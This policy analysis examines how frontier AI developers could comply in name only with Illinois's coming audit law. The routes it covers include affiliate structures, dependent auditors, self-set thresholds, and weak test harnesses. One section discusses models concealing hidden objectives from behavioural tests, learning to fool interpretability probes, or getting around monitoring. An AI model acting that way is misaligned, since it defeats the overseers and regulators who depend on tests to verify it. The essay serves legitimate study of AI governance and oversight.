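Illinois will first require independent audits of AI developers in 2028. Until then, predictions about how developers will respond must rely on the wording of the laws and on how companies now behave when outsiders test them. The earlier cases suggest four ways to comply in name only. A developer could keep a company or product outside the test's scope, hire an auditor with ties to it, write the criteria itself, or choose what gets tested. Developers already write many of their own criteria and influence what outsiders examine. The prediction that they would split companies or use fronts to escape a safety test is inferred from other industries.

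### Where the applicant ends

Like DISH in the spectrum auction, an AI developer can gain by looking small. The heaviest duties in Illinois fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. Skadden notes that California and New York use the same threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a late draft of the bill, explains that legislators responded to opponents by raising the state's threshold from $100 million and dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030. A developer with $300 million in revenue therefore avoided the stricter duties without having to reorganize.

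Illinois closely follows California's definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's text treats two companies as affiliates if the same person controls both, and a "person" can be an individual or a group acting in concert. This closes a gap that helped First Resources, because the palm oil scheme's compulsory rule applied only where the common parent was an organization. The table applies the Illinois test to invented developers, all of which train models above the law's computing threshold.

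| Developer | Revenue counted | Audit duty |
|---|---|---|
| Research company with $200 million and sales company with $400 million, same owner | $600 million | Yes |
| Laboratory with $200 million, plus a 30 percent investor with $50 billion and no say in decisions | $200 million | No |
| The same laboratory, but the investor controls its budget and hiring | $50.2 billion | Yes, if the state can establish control |
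| Laboratory with no revenue that spends $5 billion of investors' money | None | No |

The third row would cause the most trouble, because the Act doesn't define control. The FCC has six factors for judging it and the Forest Stewardship Council has eight, but Illinois officials would have to work out their own. Suppose the investor supplies all of the laboratory's chips on credit and is its only large customer. The laboratory's debts could leave it with very little independence, even if its bylaws guaranteed complete independence.

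The state might also never look for such an investor, because only large developers have to file the ownership statements that would reveal one. A laboratory that wrongly considers itself small wouldn't file. If officials find out, they can fine it $1,000 a day for the missing statement, or $365,000 for a full year, on top of the penalties for skipping the audit.

The fourth laboratory hasn't gamed anything. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are, though it is a reasonable measure of whether the company can afford an audit. Such a laboratory would still have to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

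Getting under the computing threshold by dividing up the work is harder. The Act counts the computing power used for both the original training and later modifications, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and refined with another 3 × 10²⁵ is over the limit of 10²⁶. A company that only "initiates" the training also counts as a developer, which should cover one that hires a contractor to do it. Moving to another state wouldn't help either. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that each state's law applies to any developer whose models people there can use.

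Voluntary certificates leave more room for gaming because applicants choose which part of their business to have assessed. A developer could have one cautious product assessed and advertise the result under a brand name that covers everything it makes, as the Havas group could while four of its agencies were B Corps. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone judges an organization by a part that was assessed in isolation. At an AI developer, the unassessed part may include a more capable model that only employees use.

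### The auditor's other clients

AI developers already have influence over their assessors. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers shape the timing, scope and publication of assessments, and they usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. This doesn't show that any assessor has softened a finding, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether one has.

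Illinois bans financial interests between developer and auditor, but it doesn't define "financial interest" or stop the developer from paying for the audit. An auditor that earns 80 percent of its income from one developer might therefore qualify to audit it. The clause also doesn't mention affiliates, although the Act counts their revenue when deciding who needs an audit. If a developer's parent company owned part of the auditor, the state would have to argue that the developer had an indirect interest. California's SB 813 avoids this problem by also requiring independence from the company's affiliates. It is easier to imagine a company arranging an affiliation here than under the revenue test, because the affiliation could be an ordinary investment or grant.

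The small number of developers makes auditors more dependent on each one. Suppose three auditors each have two developers as clients, and all the developers pay equal fees. An auditor that offends one client risks half its income, whereas a refrigerator certifier with 200 clients risks half a percent. The ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this risk, because the developer can still choose not to rehire the auditor next year.

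Auditors also have reasons to be strict. Clients hire them largely for their reputation, and in Illinois the lead auditor must sign the report. An auditor that approved a developer shortly before a disaster might never be hired again. But TRUSTe kept its clients for years despite its record, so a certifier can go a long time without losing business if its mistakes are hard for outsiders to see.

### Criteria written by the developer

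California's SB 53 does not prescribe particular standards for a developer's safety framework. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The European code of practice requires more but also lets developers set the main thresholds.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for an imaginary developer. In one example, a model enters a higher risk tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template notes that the European code does not prescribe these tiers and that developers are free to choose others. If one developer set the threshold at eight hours and another set it at 24, an auditor could find both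 in full compliance, even though only the first would need stronger safeguards for a model that could manage 12-hour challenges.

Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI had made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment,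 and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

A serious argument for both changes is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, it loses its influence over the technology and the public may be no safer. Both companies also made their changes openly, so neither change is nominal compliance. But an audit against the company's own framework would have given a better result after the revision, even with no change in the models. Anthropic's condition is also hard for an outsider to check, since Anthropic would be judging its own lead over competitors.

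Illinois requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, which makes it hard to weaken the framework unnoticed. But the state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, and the developer can reduce that risk by promising less. If it promises to test for 20 dangers and tests for 18, it has broken the law, but it could have complied by promising and running only ten tests.

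### Choosing what gets tested

The clearest evidence on selective testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a popularity ranking website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed that this was unfair to other developers.

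A developer can gain from this even if its variants are equally good. Suppose each variant's score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that tests one variant will on average get its true score. If it tests 27 and keeps the best, it can expect a score about 20 points too high:

10 × 2.0 = 20,

because the largest of 27 random errors is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above zero. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so choosing among them was partly ordinary product development. But readers of the ranking couldn't tell how much of a score was quality and how much was luck. A safety label would have the same problem if a developer could commission five audits and publish one.

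Even with no selection, results depend on how a tester sets up the test. A model may solve more problems with clearer instructions, more attempts or a better harness (the software that connects it to the test). METR's template therefore calls for state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so testers don't underestimate them.

Suppose a model solves 55 percent of the template's eight-hour hacking challenges with a good harness and 40 percent with a poor one. Only the first result would put the model in the higher risk tier.

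An honest tester could get either result, depending on the harness. A developer that wanted a particular result could choose the harness that produced it. On a safety test it would often want a low score, unlike on a popularity ranking. An outsider who saw only the score couldn't tell why the developer had chosen that harness.

Developers can also influence when a test is due. Under the Illinois Act, the developer's own framework describes how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. Suppose a framework requires a report when the rate at which the model helps with dangerous requests rises by five percentage points. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, five updates that each add three points would take the rate from 10 percent to 25 percent without triggering a report. METR's template also waives outside evaluation for a model that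 is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which gives developers an incentive to make that comparison come out in their favor.

### What tests of behavior cannot establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that some safety claims couldn't be verified even if the developer didn't interfere and an independent auditor chose the questions and set-up. Tests of behavior can show that a model has a dangerous ability or measure how often it gives biased answers, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

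Here the model itself may comply nominally, without the developer's knowledge. The weight of a pass depends on how well a model can hide. Suppose 5 percent of models have a hidden objective. If they pass the test as often as the other models do, a model that passes still has a 5 percent chance of having one. If they pass only 60 percent of the time, while other models pass 95 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 3 percent:

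(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.032.

Better tests therefore help to the extent that concealment is imperfect. One reply to the paper is that aviation regulators also work with probabilities, and that a careful written safety case backed by test results can be good enough to act on. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for narrow claims but not for hidden objectives, arguing that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how advanced AI fails.

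The paper's title overstates what the laws require. The paper reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, but checks only four of them against the official text. It places California's SB 53 among those that assume outside verifiers have access that they lack, but the law requires developers to describe how they manage risks and doesn't require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The paper does distinguish between what satisfies a law and what an outsider could verify. Its warning applies better to a label, since customers may take the label to mean much more than the law behind it requires.

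As a solution, the paper proposes looking inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical test trained to recognize, from a model's internal activity, when the model is doing something specific, such as deceiving a user. In one experiment the paper cites, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even with that accuracy, most flags could be false alarms if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95 of them will also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one in ten flags will be correct.

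The authors therefore want to combine probes with evidence from two other tests: disabling parts of the model to see whether its behavior changes, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the developer's analysis on sealed hardware to keep the model's parameters secret. The developer could not negotiate the pass marks below a set minimum, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the analysis failed.

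This is feasible now for probes and some smaller tests on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but it is not yet practical in full on the largest models, which are the ones the new laws cover. A developer could also train a model to produce internal activity that satisfies the probe without making the model safer, a risk the authors acknowledge. The pilot they describe would test claims such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", which is useful to check but much more concrete than the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

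A developer can also make a more limited claim by restricting what a model can do, monitoring it, and arguing that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it had a hidden objective. An auditor can test restrictions and monitoring much more directly than motives, although the argument fails if the model gets around them. Seth and Sankarapu regard this approach as a complement to internal evidence. They say they would substantially revise their view if, within two or three years, testers routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model, or if internal evidence proved no better than good behavioral tests.

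### How AI developers differ from earlier applicants

An official who oversees only a few companies can know each of them well. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the Act will cover only a handful of developers at first, whereas the SBA had thousands of firms in its 8(a) program. A large AI company would also find it difficult to pass off a subsidiary as an unknown start-up, because journalists and investors follow its chip purchases. This advantage may shrink as more models pass the computing threshold. Mondaq reports a projection that about 30 will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though one developer may own many of them.

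Rivals have the motive and skill to expose false claims. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was written partly by researchers at Cohere, which competes with Meta. Laboratories can test each other's public models, as appliance makers test each other's refrigerators. But they can't test a model that a competitor uses only internally, and they may keep quiet about a weakness they share. Large corporate customers can hire specialists to read an audit report, which few visitors to websites with TRUSTe's seal could have done. But these customers mostly want to know whether a product will work safely in their own business. A bank, for example, has less reason to pay for evidence about whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon.

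On the other hand, a developer can change a model overnight after it has been tested, unlike a refrigerator. Much of the evidence about a model's safety is also confidential for good reason, since a detailed account of how it helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. Illinois gives even its attorney general access to the audit report "with redactions". In South Africa and the veteran program, outsiders could at least compare a firm's claims with visible facts, such as who turned up to do the work.

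The shortage of qualified auditors makes all of this worse. An agency can't easily disqualify a lenient auditor if nobody else can do the job, and the best-trained replacements may be working for the developers.

These differences make some ways of gaming a label more likely than others. Fronts and hidden subsidiaries look unattractive while there are few developers and many people are watching them. They also cost more than the alternatives, and a developer doesn't need them while it can write its own thresholds and influence the test. If governments take those choices away, it will matter more which entities count as part of the company.

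### Design choices and their costs

The obvious response to a developer that submits only its safest product is to audit every model its corporate group trains, including internal ones. The law would list signs that one company controls another, such as large loans, vetoes and dependence on one customer. This is difficult in AI because a few technology companies both invest in laboratories and sell them computing power. A broad definition of control could treat two competing laboratories as one group because they share an investor, and make each answer for the other's conduct. Investors might then give up the vetoes they would need to stop something reckless. The Forest Stewardship Council's approach of presuming control but letting the company rebut it would reduce this problem but lead to more disputes.

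To make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit, a public body could assign them and pay them from a fee on developers. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so it has a way to collect the money. Developers could object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement. However, an assigned auditor may know less about a developer's systems than one the developer would have hired, and a poor choice by the public body would affect every developer. Developers would also have to show their most valuable secrets to people they didn't choose.

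Unannounced checks can be cheap if they use the public version of a model. A tester opens an ordinary account on a random day, much as Energy Star's testers were supposed to buy appliances off the shelf. Suppose a developer weakens its filters for 30 days of the year. One random check has about an 8 percent chance of falling in that period, but 12 independent checks have a 64 percent chance that at least one does:

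1 − (335/365)¹² ≈ 0.64.

A single audit on a date the developer knows in advance could miss the change. Surprise visits to a laboratory create a security risk, because they let strangers in at short notice. They may be worth that risk only for internal models, which a tester can't reach through an ordinary account.

Minimum requirements would stop developers from setting their own thresholds as high as they like. A regulator could specify the tests that every model must undergo and the results that require extra safeguards, and let developers adopt stricter limits. It would also need rules on the harness and the number of attempts, since both affect the result. But experts disagree about where to set the limits, and a wrong number in a regulation could last for years. Published test questions would quickly become useless, so the regulator would have to keep some secret, which would leave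 developers less sure of what they had to pass.

Because models change, a label could expire after a fixed period or when the model differs too much from the version the auditor examined. Comparing each update with that version, instead of with the previous release, would prevent a developer from keeping the label while making a large change in small steps. Frequent renewal is expensive, since a developer with four major releases a year might have to pay for four audits instead of one. A large company could afford that, but there may not be enough auditors, and a small developer might delay a safety fix if it would void the label.

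Clear notice and a right to cure would protect developers from rules that officials make up afterwards. Unlike the FCC's Wireless Bureau, an AI regulator should publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting a framework, even though lawyers will study them for loopholes. Illinois currently gives developers no set period to fix a violation before the state can seek a penalty, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity. A chance to correct honest mistakes would encourage developers to report them. But the FCC's objection to cures applies here too, because a company that can always fix what an auditor finds has little reason to comply beforehand. The regulator could limit the right to cure to problems the developer disclosed itself, allow it once for each kind of problem, and require the developer to withdraw the label or restrict the model until the auditor confirms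 the repair.
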